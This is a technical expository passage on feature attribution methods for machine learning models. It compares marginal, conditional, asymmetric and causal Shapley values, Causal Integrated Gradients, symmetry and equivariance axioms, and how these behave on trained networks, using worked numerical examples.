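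The marginal version gives each input its value minus its average, so the shares are (1, 1, 0). In the conditional version, learning one input can change what we expect of another. Among examples with x₁ = 1, x₃ averages 0.8, so learning x₁ raises the expected output by 1.8. Learning afterwards that x₃ is 0 lowers it by 0.8. If we learn x₃ first, its value equals its average and the expected output stays the same, and learning x₁ then adds 1.

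| Order | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ before x₃ | 1.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| x₃ before x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

So x₁ receives more credit than x₂, although the two are interchangeable in F and have the same value and average. The extra credit arises because a high x₁ usually comes with a high x₃.

The correlation can also reduce an input's share. With the same data, suppose the function is only x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 1, 1). If we learn x₃ first, we expect x₁ to be 0.8, so x₃ receives 0.8 and x₁ only 0.2. If we learn x₁ first, it receives 1 and x₃ receives nothing. The average shares are (0.6, 1, 0.4), so x₁ now receives less than x₂, and x₃ receives credit although the function ignores it.

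This violates the dummy axiom, as in the earlier diabetes example, where sex received credit although the model ignored it. Sundararajan and Najmi also show that an input's share can move in the wrong direction. Their function is 100x₁ + x₂, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. At x₁ = 1, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output, but the share of x₂ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. In these data, x₂ is 0 only when x₁ is 1, so x₂ = 0 implies a high output.

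Sundararajan and Najmi also list linearity among the failures, but their example changes the set of players, because each function's game includes only the inputs it uses. If both inputs are players in every game, linearity holds. Each input in their example then receives 11.25 for one function, 2 for the other and 13.25 for the sum.

### Allowing only orders that respect causation

Even when two inputs are interchangeable in both the function and the data, one may cause the other. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that an explanation should be able to show this. They keep efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom but drop symmetry, so they can give unequal weights to the orders in which inputs are added. To favour root causes, they exclude every order that puts an effect before its known cause and weight the rest equally.

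Suppose x₂ is always a copy of x₁, both have mean 0, and F = x₁ + x₂ is evaluated at (1, 1). Learning either input reveals the other, so whichever comes first receives the whole output of 2. The ordinary conditional Shapley value averages the two orders and gives (1, 1). If x₁ causes x₂ and causes must come before effects, only the order with x₁ first is allowed, which gives (2, 0).

This inequality violates both symmetry preservation and Shapley's symmetry axiom, because x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable players in the game. However, it does not depend on how the inputs are numbered. If we swap the inputs' names and update the causal graph to match, their shares also swap.

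Frye and colleagues object that symmetry spreads credit evenly over redundant inputs, although a user may prefer an explanation that includes only the root cause. They suggest that relevant inputs that meet the axiom's condition usually determine each other, as the copies do. But two independent fair coins are also interchangeable players for AND at (1, 1), and the redundancy argument gives no reason to treat them unequally, because neither coin determines the other.

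Frye and colleagues tested their method in four ways.

A network trained on census data predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its asymmetric Shapley values used only orderings in which age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. The asymmetric value was larger because sex also helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so this value measures more than the network's direct use of sex.

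In a college admissions example, Frye and colleagues used the reverse approach, placing an effect before its cause. They generated artificial data in which men and women apply to different departments, one of which is more competitive. In the "fair" data, 62% of men and 38% of women get in, and the gap comes only from the departments they choose. In the "unfair" data, unrecorded referrals also favour men, and the figures are 64% and 36%. They placed department before gender, so that gender receives credit only for what department does not explain. Gender's share of the credit was close to zero for the fair data and clearly above zero for the unfair data. Ordinary Shapley values cannot make this distinction, because gender predicts department in both data sets.

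The printed formula for the fair data has an error that makes the women's preferred department easier to enter, so it would admit 62% of women and 38% of men. The error does not affect the logic of the test. A more important limitation is that an analyst must first decide that choice of department is a fair reason for unequal admission rates.

They trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When they introduced the steps in time order, the shares of credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. The ordinary values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. Each recording is an arbitrary slice of continuous activity, so no part of it is systematically more informative than another. The early steps probably received more credit only because they came first, and reversing the order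 would probably favour the end. The comparison also changed the game as well as the ordering, since the ordinary values used the marginal version and the asymmetric values used the conditional version.

The running total of the asymmetric shares up to a given time step estimates how accurate a model could be using only the steps so far. To check this, Frye and colleagues trained a separate network for each cut-off, and the accuracies closely matched the totals. Each unequal share therefore represents the accuracy gained by adding that step, which is useful for deciding how long to record, whether or not the division is fair.

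### Causal Shapley values: changing the game instead of the orders

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, show that an attribution can reflect causes without excluding any orders. They average over all orders, as Shapley did, but define v(S) by what would happen if someone set the inputs in S to their actual values. Setting an input changes its effects but not its causes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

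v(S) = E[F(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where E is the average and "do" marks values that someone sets instead of merely observing.

In the example with the copy, setting x₁ to 1 also makes x₂ equal to 1, so the output is 2. Setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ at its average of 0, so the output is 1. Adding x₁ first gives attributions of (2, 0), adding x₂ first gives (1, 1), and the average is (1.5, 0.5). Shapley's symmetry axiom allows these unequal shares because v({1}) = 2 and v({2}) = 1. As Heskes and colleagues note, the axiom concerns what each input contributes to the game, not the function itself.

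They compare the methods on a model that uses only one of two correlated inputs. Suppose F = x₂ at (1, 1), both inputs average 0, and x₂ averages 0.8 among examples with x₁ = 1. The same correlation can arise from four causal structures:

| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| x₂ causes x₁ | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
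| A hidden third factor causes both | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Each influences the other | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |

The marginal and conditional shares are the same in every row because neither version uses the causal structure. The asymmetric version uses it but still gives x₁ credit when a hidden factor produces the correlation, even though changing x₁ would then have no effect on x₂ or the output. This error occurs because Frye and colleagues restrict the orders but still calculate v(S) from observed correlations.

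Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal values explained both days in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. The asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and the causal values divided the credit between season and temperature.

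Asymmetric values can also change abruptly. XOR is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the output at (1, 1) is 0, which is 1/2 below average, and ordinary Shapley values give each input −1/4. Adding a causal link of strength zero from x₁ to x₂ changes neither the function nor the data, but asymmetric values then use only the order "x₁, then x₂", so the shares become (0, −1/2). The causal values stay at −1/4 each because setting x₁ still has no effect on x₂.

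Despite this instability, Heskes and colleagues think excluding orders may be preferable when events follow a clear sequence in time. They cite one psychological theory that people judge causes by considering several scenarios, which resembles averaging over orders, and another that people mainly blame the root cause. They did not test which explanations people prefer, and they call for user studies.

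### Causal Integrated Gradients: equal positions in the graph

Shapley methods that account for dependencies become very slow with thousands of inputs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (CIG), from October 2026, instead adapts integrated gradients (IG), which is much faster. CIG uses the same straight line from baseline to input as IG, but splits each input's movement into a part predicted from that input's causes and a remainder. A separate model fitted to the data makes the predictions. The causes receive credit for the predicted part, and the input keeps credit for the remainder.

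Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the input is (1, 1, 0) and the baseline is all zeros. Suppose also that x₁ causes x₃, and that the predicted value of x₃ is 0.8x₁. When x₁ rises from 0 to 1, it receives 1 for its direct effect on the output and 0.8 for its effect through x₃. But x₃ stays at 0, so it receives −0.8, the difference between its actual and predicted values. The attributions are therefore (1.8, 1, −0.8), whereas IG gives (1, 1, 0).

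"Causal Integrated Gradients" guarantees equal shares for two inputs with equal values and equal baseline values only if, in addition to the symmetry of F:

- they have the same parents in the causal graph, that is, the same direct causes
- they have the same children, that is, the same direct effects
- the same rule predicts each of them from their parents, and the rules that predict their children treat the two inputs interchangeably

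In the example, x₁ has a child and x₂ does not. If both caused x₃, and x₃ were predicted as 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂, the attributions would be (1.4, 1.4, −0.8), so x₁ and x₂ would again receive equal attributions. But a model fitted to finite data will rarely learn exactly the same coefficient for both, so small differences are likely to remain.

Two inputs can't meet these conditions if one causes the other, because the cause would need to be its own parent. The paper describes unequal treatment of inputs in different positions as deliberate. The method also deliberately violates the dummy axiom by allowing an input that F ignores to receive credit for its effect on one that F uses.

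The example with the copy shows what each method adds to the requirement for equal shares. For F = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), where x₁ causes its copy x₂:

| Method | Shares | What must stay the same when the inputs swap roles |
|---|---|---|
| IG or baseline Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 1) | function |
| Marginal or conditional Shapley | (1, 1) | function and data |
| Causal Shapley | (1.5, 0.5) | function, data and causal structure |
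| Asymmetric Shapley, causes first | (2, 0) | function, data and causal order |
| CIG, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 0) | function, causal graph and prediction rules |

The paper tests CIG on artificial data with known causal effects and up to 1,000 inputs. For inputs with no causes of their own, CIG's importance ranking almost exactly matched the ranking by true effect. Causal Shapley values came close but took far longer to compute, and IG did much worse.

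In an experiment with real blood cells, the model predicted whether each cell had received interferon-β, a protein involved in immune responses. Compared with IG and DeepSHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT, CIG gave higher ranks to the genes that regulate the response to interferon-β. But IG and DeepSHAP were better at finding the genes whose activity differed between treated and untreated cells. Those differences are often effects of the regulators, so the better ranking depends on whether a biologist is looking for causes or for signs of the response.

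The method also depends on the graph. In the paper's tests, removing or reversing causal links made the results worse, while adding false ones did little harm. A hidden common cause can also distort the attributions, and a better prediction model would not fix this.

### Dividing risk: the whole distribution becomes the input

In finance, attribution can be used to explain the data distribution itself. In *Explaining Risks*, Chen (2025) asks how to divide the risk of a model's output among its inputs, where risk is a measure such as the standard deviation of a portfolio's daily return. The inputs are then random quantities rather than single values, so Chen's symmetry axiom requires equal shares only if the two inputs are interchangeable in both the function and the data, and have equal baseline values.

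Suppose a portfolio's return is X₁ + X₂, the sum of the returns on two independent assets with standard deviations of 3% and 4%. The portfolio's standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5%. Chen applies the Shapley value to a game in which absent assets have a constant return of zero:

| Order | Risk due to X₁ | Risk due to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, then X₂ | 3 | 2 |
| X₂, then X₁ | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

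The function is symmetric, but hardly anyone would insist that the riskier asset receive the same share of the risk. If both standard deviations were 3%, the total would be about 4.24%, and each asset would receive half.

The example also shows why Chen does not require linearity in the model. Alone, the two assets have risks of 3 and 4, which add up to 7, but the portfolio's risk is only 5 because gains on one asset can offset losses on the other. Linearity would therefore contradict completeness and dummy. Other rules also satisfy Chen's axioms for such a portfolio, including Euler's decomposition, a standard method in finance, which gives 1.8 and 3.2 instead of 2 and 3.

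Chen's axiom can also require equal shares where ordinary symmetry preservation does not. Suppose a bank measures risk by value at risk, a loss that the portfolio exceeds on only a small percentage of days. The bank could find a day with exactly that loss and divide it between the portfolio's two assets. If one asset lost 9 that day and the other lost 1, ordinary attribution would give them 9 and 1. But if the two assets are interchangeable in the data, the losses could just as easily have been reversed, so Chen considers the unequal shares unfair as a division of risk, even though they correctly account for that day's loss.

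### Blame for the network or blame for the world

"Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI" gives the strongest argument for judging inputs only by their role in the network. It distinguishes a feature of the world from the number entered into a program. Raising the temperature outdoors may change the humidity, but typing in a higher temperature changes no other entry. The program's output depends only on its entries, so an explanation of the program should vary one entry without adjusting the others to match. This leads to the marginal version, even in Pearl's terms. An input that the program ignores then always receives zero. Developers need this when looking for a bug, as do auditors when checking whether the program uses a protected attribute.

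One reply is that such changes create impossible cases. Frye and colleagues mention a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". No such person appears in the training data, so the network's output for that record may tell us little about its behaviour on real people. Defenders can answer that the output is still a fact about the network, and perhaps one worth knowing if the network might receive unusual inputs. But averaging over many impossible cases can affect the explanation of an ordinary one.

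A second reply is that the marginal version misses indirect influence. If a network uses marital status but not sex, sex receives zero attribution even if it strongly affects the inputs the network uses. Heskes and colleagues make the same complaint about genetic markers, which may influence a prediction only indirectly. Someone who wants to change an outcome in the world needs to know about these effects, and this is the best argument for causal attribution. An explanation that considers only a day's temperature also leaves out the relevant fact that the day was cooler than usual for October.

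The main objection to causal attribution is that its results depend on a causal graph that may be wrong. Two analysts with different graphs can blame different inputs for the same output of the same network. Frye and colleagues accept this and say users should include only causal relationships that an expert has verified. Expert knowledge reduces the risk of error, but the result still does not describe the network. "Causal Integrated Gradients" warns against using its method to debug a model's peculiar behaviour.

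The experiments show that each method measures what its designers intended, but they cannot settle the dispute, because each side chose a standard that favours its own method. "Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI" tests linear models and treats an input's coefficient times the input's distance from its average as the correct attribution. The marginal version calculates this same quantity for a linear model, so the conditional version could only match it or do worse. The benchmark for CIG uses causal effects as the correct answer, which puts IG at a similar disadvantage.

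Plain conditional values fit neither purpose well. They can credit an input that the network ignores, even when changing that input in the world would have no effect. They show how much learning an input's value changes our expectation of the output, which matters when deciding which measurements to collect, as in the experiment with brain signals.

An analyst may want to know both what the network does and what would happen in the world. Heskes and colleagues split each causal Shapley value into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other inputs, but the direct effect does not isolate the network's role. In the example with the copy, the direct effects are (1, 0.5) and the indirect effects are (0.5, 0). The direct effects are unequal even though F is symmetric, because setting x₁ first also moves x₂ to its final value, so setting x₂ afterwards adds nothing. The analyst therefore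 also has to calculate the marginal values, which are (1, 1).

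## Stronger symmetry requirements: unequal values and groups of transformations

Asymmetric Shapley values deliberately drop symmetry preservation. Other researchers have tried to strengthen it, because it places no condition on interchangeable inputs with different values, such as x₁ and x₂ in x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3). Two works from 2025 define axioms for this case with similar names. *Strong symmetry* requires the two inputs to receive equal shares whatever their values, which contradicts the basic axioms. *Strong symmetry-preserving* requires only that swapping the values swaps the shares. This second requirement extends to other transformations. For example, if an image is shifted, its attributions should shift with it. Researchers have measured how closely attributions in trained networks meet this requirement.

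### Equal shares whatever the values

Strong symmetry comes from *Feature Attribution from First Principles* by Magamed Taimeskhanov and Damien Garreau. For a swap of two inputs, it requires:

If F is symmetric in i and j, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = Aⱼ(x, x′, F) for every input x.

For F = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), linearity, dummy and completeness determine the shares, as they did for 2x₁ + x₂ earlier. The shares must be (1, 3), but strong symmetry and completeness would require (2, 2).

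Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove the conflict with step functions. Let s(z) be 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, and take F = s(x₁) + s(x₂) with a baseline where both inputs are negative. At (1, −1), only the first step equals 1, and the basic axioms give shares of (1, 0). Strong symmetry would give half the credit to the second input, even though its step is still 0.

Strong symmetry is compatible with any two of the three basic axioms. Each of these rules satisfies it and violates only one of them:

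| Rule | Shares for x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3) | Violates |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the change in output evenly among all inputs | (2, 2) | dummy |
| Give each input its average derivative over a fixed square of input values | (1, 1) | completeness |
| Calculate integrated gradients (IG), then divide the total for symmetric inputs evenly among them | (2, 2) | linearity |

None of them is attractive. The second ignores the input it should explain. The third changes abruptly, giving (2, 2) for x₁ + x₂ but (1, 3.003) for x₁ + 1.001x₂.

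Taimeskhanov and Garreau see the conflict as one of several signs that the usual axioms are too rigid. For example, completeness without a baseline contradicts dummy, because completeness requires the attributions for a constant function to add up to the constant, while dummy requires each of them to be zero. They therefore keep only linearity. They choose attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build the attributions for other models from these.

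In their two-input example, each input's attribution is the average output when that input keeps its value and the other varies between 0 and 1. For x₁ + x₂ at (0.2, 0.6), the attributions are 0.7 and 1.1, which add up to 1.8 although the output is 0.8. Giving up completeness and dummy allows a wider choice of methods, but this one still does not satisfy strong symmetry because the two attributions are unequal.

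The conflict is a better argument against strong symmetry than against the basic axioms. At (1, 3), the second input is three times as far from its baseline as the first, which is a relevant difference.

### Swapping the values swaps the shares

The weaker axiom appears in an appendix to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Let x* and x′* be the input and the baseline with entries i and j swapped. Strong symmetry-preserving then requires:

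If F is symmetric in i and j, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = Aⱼ(x*, x′*, F).

For x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0, 0), shares of (1, 3) at the point (1, 3) and (3, 1) at the point (3, 1) satisfy the axiom, because swapping the two input values also swaps their shares. If the two inputs have equal values and equal baseline values, the swap changes nothing, and the axiom reduces to symmetry preservation.

Relabelling invariance implies this axiom. The axiom still rules out some methods that preserve symmetry, such as the earlier one that gave (0, 3) for x₁x₂ at both (1, 3) and (3, 1).

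Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered the axiom as a way to single out IG among path methods, but found a counterexample. Their method allows inputs between 0 and 2 and uses IG's straight line except in two cases:

- From (1, 0) to (2, 1), it goes through (2, 0).
- From (0, 1) to (1, 2), it goes through (0, 2).

The two routes are mirror images. On the first, x₁ changes first and receives F(2, 0) − F(1, 0), and x₂ then receives F(2, 1) − F(2, 0). On the second, x₂ changes first and receives F(0, 2) − F(0, 1), and x₁ then receives F(1, 2) − F(0, 2). If F is symmetric, the input that changes first receives the same amount on both routes, and so does the input that changes second. Everywhere else the method is the same as IG, which satisfies the axiom.

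For x₁x₂, the method clearly differs from IG:

| Baseline and input | Bent route | IG |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (1/2, 3/2) |
| (0, 1) to (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (3/2, 1/2) |

The axiom allows both the method with an exception for two pairs of points, which looks artificial, and the path whose exponents depend on distance, which uses one formula for all inputs. Affine scale invariance rules out both methods. For example, subtracting 1 from x₁ turns the first case into a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the first method uses a straight line.

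### From swaps to groups of transformations

Symmetry preservation rarely applies to a real image classifier, because swapping two pixels of a photograph usually changes the output at least slightly. But the output may stay the same if the whole image shifts by one pixel. Likewise, a model's output may stay the same if the points describing a three-dimensional object are listed in a different order, or if the atoms in a molecule are renumbered.

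Mathematicians describe such transformations as a group. A group includes the transformation that changes nothing, a way to undo each transformation, and the result of applying any two in succession. Let P now be any reordering of the inputs in a group, not only a swap. A model is *invariant* under the group if F(Px) = F(x) for every P and x. An attribution method is *equivariant* if

A(Px, x′, F) = P A(x, x′, F).

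If a picture of a cat moves one pixel to the right, the attribution map should therefore do the same.

The relabelling argument connects this to the other requirements. They differ in what the transformation leaves unchanged:

| Requirement | Unchanged by P | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling invariance | nothing in particular | A(Px, Px′, F∘P⁻¹) = P A(x, x′, F) |
| Strong symmetry-preserving (swaps) | F | A(Px, Px′, F) = P A(x, x′, F), for the two swapped inputs |
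| Equivariance | F and x′ | A(Px, x′, F) = P A(x, x′, F) |
| Symmetry preservation (swaps) | F, x′ and x | A(x, x′, F) = P A(x, x′, F) |

Symmetry preservation is the special case of equivariance in which P is a swap that leaves the input and the baseline unchanged. Strong symmetry is too strict because it imposes the condition in the last row even when P changes x.

Equivariance can require equal shares even if no two inputs are symmetric. Consider

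F = x₁x₂² + x₂x₃² + x₃x₁².

Moving every value one place along, with the last going to the front, leaves F unchanged, but swapping two values can change it, since F(1, 2, 0) = 4 and F(2, 1, 0) = 2. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the shift leaves the input and baseline unchanged too, so an equivariant method must give all three inputs the same share. IG gives (1, 1, 1), but raising the inputs one at a time in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives (0, 1, 2).

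A method can be equivariant under one group but not another. Spectral IG, the method of Kim and colleagues, is equivariant under reflections and quarter turns of an image but not under swaps of two pixels.

### When the attribution map moves with the input

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, made equivariance a test for attribution methods. They prove that IG, gradient times input, and removing one input at a time are equivariant for an invariant model under two conditions:

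- The transformations do not change the baseline.
- The transformations only reorder the inputs.

A black image meets the first condition for shifts because shifting it changes nothing, but a photograph does not meet it. By the relabelling argument, the same two conditions are enough for any relabelling-invariant method, including the exact Shapley value.

To see why the second condition matters, take F = x₁² + x₂², which does not change when the point (x₁, x₂) is rotated around (0, 0). At (1, 0) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0). After a rotation by 30°, the point is about (0.87, 0.5) and IG gives (0.75, 0.25). Equivariance would require the attribution to rotate to (0.87, 0.5) as well, but those shares add up to 1.37, and IG's shares must add up to the output, which is still 1. The plain gradient does not have to add up to the output, and Crabbé and van der Schaar show that it is equivariant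 under rotations too.

They also define a score for methods that are only approximately equivariant. For each transformation, they compute the cosine similarity between the attributions for the transformed input and the transformed attributions for the original input. Cosine similarity is 1 if one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. The score is the average of these similarities over the group.

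For example, take x₁ + x₂ at (1, 0) with the unequal baseline (0, 0.5). IG gives (1, −0.5), which becomes (−0.5, 1) when swapped. But at the swapped input (0, 1), IG gives (0, 0.5). The cosine similarity between (−0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) is about 0.89. Averaging this with the 1 that the identity transformation always contributes gives a score of about 0.95. With baseline (0, 0), the score would be exactly 1.

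An attribution can score 1 without being useful. A method that gave every pixel the same positive number, for example, would score 1 for shifts. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore present the score as one test among several. A more common test measures whether small changes to the input alter the explanation. In a network for heartbeat recordings, examples with less stable explanations tended to have less equivariant ones, but the relationship was loose, with correlations between the two measures ranging from −0.62 for IG to −0.23 for removing one input at a time.

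### Measurements on invariant networks

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested networks on several kinds of data:

| Data | Network | Transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings with 187 time steps | convolutional | shifts in time |
| Molecules | graph neural network | renumbering the atoms |
| Objects made of 1,000 points | Deep Set | reordering the points |
| Film reviews | bag-of-words | reordering the words |
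| Pictures of clothing | convolutional | horizontal and vertical shifts |
| Two sets of photographs | wide residual network | quarter turns and reflections |

All of these networks except the ones for photographs are exactly invariant by design. For instance, a bag-of-words network counts the words and ignores their order. 1,000 points can be reordered in far too many ways to test them all, so the researchers drew 50 random reorderings for each object, and did the same for the molecules.

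On the exactly invariant networks, the failures came from methods with random baselines. Gradient SHAP (a method closely related to expected gradients) and feature permutation (which replaces an input with its value from a random example) consistently scored below 1. On the molecules and the point clouds, all the other attribution methods tested scored about 1. These methods used a baseline of zeros, which stays the same under any reordering.

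Gradient SHAP could fail badly. In five clothing images, the cosine similarity was between 0.06 and 0.21, even though shifting the image barely changed the network's prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the scores are not typical.

Random baselines can break equivariance for the same two reasons that they can break symmetry preservation. The distribution of baselines may change under the transformation, as when most training photographs have the sky at the top, or the program may draw different baselines for the transformed input. Crabbé and van der Schaar say that if IG is equivariant, so is expected gradients, but they omit the condition that the transformation must leave the baseline distribution unchanged.

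The equivariance theorems do not cover DeepLIFT, which gave unequal shares in the two-step network for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) even though swapping x₁ and x₂ does not change that network's output. DeepLIFT's scores still shift with the input in a convolutional network whose edges wrap around, such as the heartbeat network, because the network applies the same weights at every position.

Some explanations list the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and this list should stay the same when the input shifts or turns. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how well this holds on photographs from a different collection than the network's training data. Two methods based on the training loss scored 0.99. A method that compares the network's internal representations scored 0.98 when it used a layer designed to be invariant, but 0.64 when it used an earlier layer whose values move with the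 image.

### Nearly invariant networks

Many networks learn to give similar outputs for transformed inputs without being exactly invariant, but their attributions can be much less consistent than their outputs. On the same photographs, the scores were 0.87 for IG, 0.85 for DeepLIFT and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. Crabbé and van der Schaar also followed a photograph classifier during training and found that its output stayed almost invariant while its gradient lost its equivariance.

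A small ripple in the output is enough to cause this. Take

F = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)),

with the angle in radians. The output is always within 0.01 of the symmetric function x₁ + x₂. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ripple adds 1 to the derivative for x₁ and subtracts 1 from the derivative for x₂. IG therefore gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 1).

The Shapley value gives about (0.995, 1.005), because it uses only outputs. If a model's output is always within ε of a symmetric function's, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the corresponding value for that function. This guarantee is less useful for images, where a single pixel's share may be smaller than 2ε. Crabbé and van der Schaar did not test input-removal methods on the photograph networks, because these methods need too many evaluations for large images.

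They warn that a method that scores well on an invariant network may not score well on a nearly invariant one.

### Averaging over the group

If an explanation should stay the same under every transformation in a group, averaging it over the group makes it do so. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on explanations that list the human-defined concepts, such as "shoe", present in an input. The invariance score rose as they averaged over more transformations and reached 1 when they used the whole group.

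The same average is wrong for an attribution map, which should move with the input. For x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0, 0), averaging the attributions at (1, 3) and (3, 1) gives (2, 2) at both points, as strong symmetry would require. Equivariance instead requires undoing each transformation before averaging:

Ā(x) = average over all P in the group of P⁻¹A(Px, x′, F).

Now the swapped input's shares of (3, 1) change back to (1, 3) before averaging, so the result is (1, 3). The correction also repairs the fixed-order method for x₁x₂² + x₂x₃² + x₃x₁². At (1, 1, 1), the method gives (0, 1, 2) for every shift of the input. Undoing the three shifts gives (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which average to (1, 1, 1).

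If the method satisfies relabelling invariance, undoing the transformations has the same effect as averaging over transformed baselines. For two inputs and the baseline (0, 0.5), this means averaging over that baseline and the swapped baseline (0.5, 0), as in the earlier remedy for expected gradients.

*DAVE* (2026) uses a related average for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches. It averages over small spatial transformations, such as slight rotations, to keep the part of the attribution map that moves consistently with the image and suppress the rest.

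Averaging can also hide a real asymmetry in the model. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its head in a normal photograph and by its tail in the mirror image. An averaged map would highlight both, although the classifier relies on only one in each image. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend averaging only if the model is invariant, and prefer methods that need no correction. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) instead changes the model, using the equivariance of the attributions as a training signal so that the network learns to rely on the same parts of an object after a transformation.

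## Trained networks: unwanted symmetry, and twin features treated unequally

Training rarely makes two inputs of a network exactly interchangeable, so symmetry preservation seldom applies directly. The axiom is still useful when a network's architecture makes inputs interchangeable by mistake, because equal attributions can reveal the fault. When two inputs are only nearly symmetric, integrated gradients (IG) gives them nearly equal attributions. But the axiom does not guarantee equal attributions for two features that carry the same information, because training can give them very different weights.

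### Identical scores for different atoms

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. The input describes each atom by its type, and each pair of atoms by their bond type or their distance in the molecule. The baseline sets all these features to zero.

In a network called W1N2, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This was surprising because an atom's effect should depend on its neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully convolve the atom and atom-pair features. As a result, all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically. For example, two carbon atoms, each bonded to three hydrogens, would contribute equally even if one had its fourth bond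 to oxygen and the other to nitrogen.

The identical scores were evidence of a fault but did not prove it. Inputs with different roles can receive equal shares at some points, as x₁ and x₂ do in x₁ + x₂² at (1, 1). Some atoms should also receive equal attributions, such as the six carbon atoms of benzene, which all have the same surroundings. Proving that the equality held for every molecule required examining the architecture.

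A method that violates symmetry preservation could have hidden the fault. Suppose two such atoms contribute h₁ and h₂, which both rise from 0 to 1, and the network's score is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). IG gives each atom 1/2, but a method that raises h₁ first and then h₂ gives them 0 and 1. A chemist who saw these unequal scores would have no reason to investigate, because a working network should produce different scores for atoms with different neighbours.

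If a symmetry-preserving method gives unequal attributions to two inputs with equal values and equal baseline values, the function is not symmetric in those inputs. This inference fails for a method that can violate symmetry, because such a method may give unequal attributions even when the function is symmetric.

### How IG behaves near symmetry

Suppose inputs i and j both move the same distance Δ from baseline to actual value. Subtracting their IG formulas gives

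IGᵢ − IGⱼ = Δ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ − ∂F/∂xⱼ) dt.

The difference between the shares is therefore Δ times the average difference between the two derivatives along the path. If the derivatives are always within ε of each other, the shares differ by at most ε|Δ|.

The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so the two derivatives of the earlier logistic model, Sigmoid(x₁ + 1.001x₂), differ by at most 0.00025. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the shares can differ by no more than that, and the actual difference is about 0.00019.

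If the inputs move different distances, the shares can differ by a further |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| times the size of the average derivative for xⱼ. The bound requires the derivatives to be close, not just the outputs. The earlier function with a small ripple stayed within 0.01 of x₁ + x₂, but its derivatives differed by 2 and IG gave (2, 0).

Other methods can change abruptly even when the derivatives are close. Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, first moves the input with the smaller derivative. For (1 + x₁)(1 + cx₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), a tiny change in c reverses the order:

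| c | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | (1.4995, 1.4985) | (1.999, 0.999) |
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 1.001 | (1.5005, 1.5015) | (1, 2.002) |

Both methods preserve symmetry when c = 1. But c is almost never exactly 1 in a trained network, and for any other value only IG gives nearly equal shares. Even IG isn't guaranteed to do so at tied maxima, where the derivatives do not exist.

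A program that calculates IG already has both derivatives at every step, so it can report the largest difference between them. This reveals more than comparing the shares alone, because differences of opposite sign along the path can cancel in the shares.

### Two features with the same information

Suppose a data set contains the same measurement twice, so that x₁ = x₂ = z in every example, and the target is 2z. Every model of the form wx₁ + (2 − w)x₂ then fits the data perfectly. With a baseline of zeros, the basic axioms require attributions of wz and (2 − w)z:

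| w | Model | Attributions at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) |
| 1.5 | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | 2x₁ | (2, 0) |
| 3 | 3x₁ − x₂ | (3, −1) |

Even the sign of an attribution can depend on which of these models training happens to produce. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites an example with real data from Brunet and colleagues, in which models with nearly identical accuracy assigned attributions of opposite sign to the same feature.

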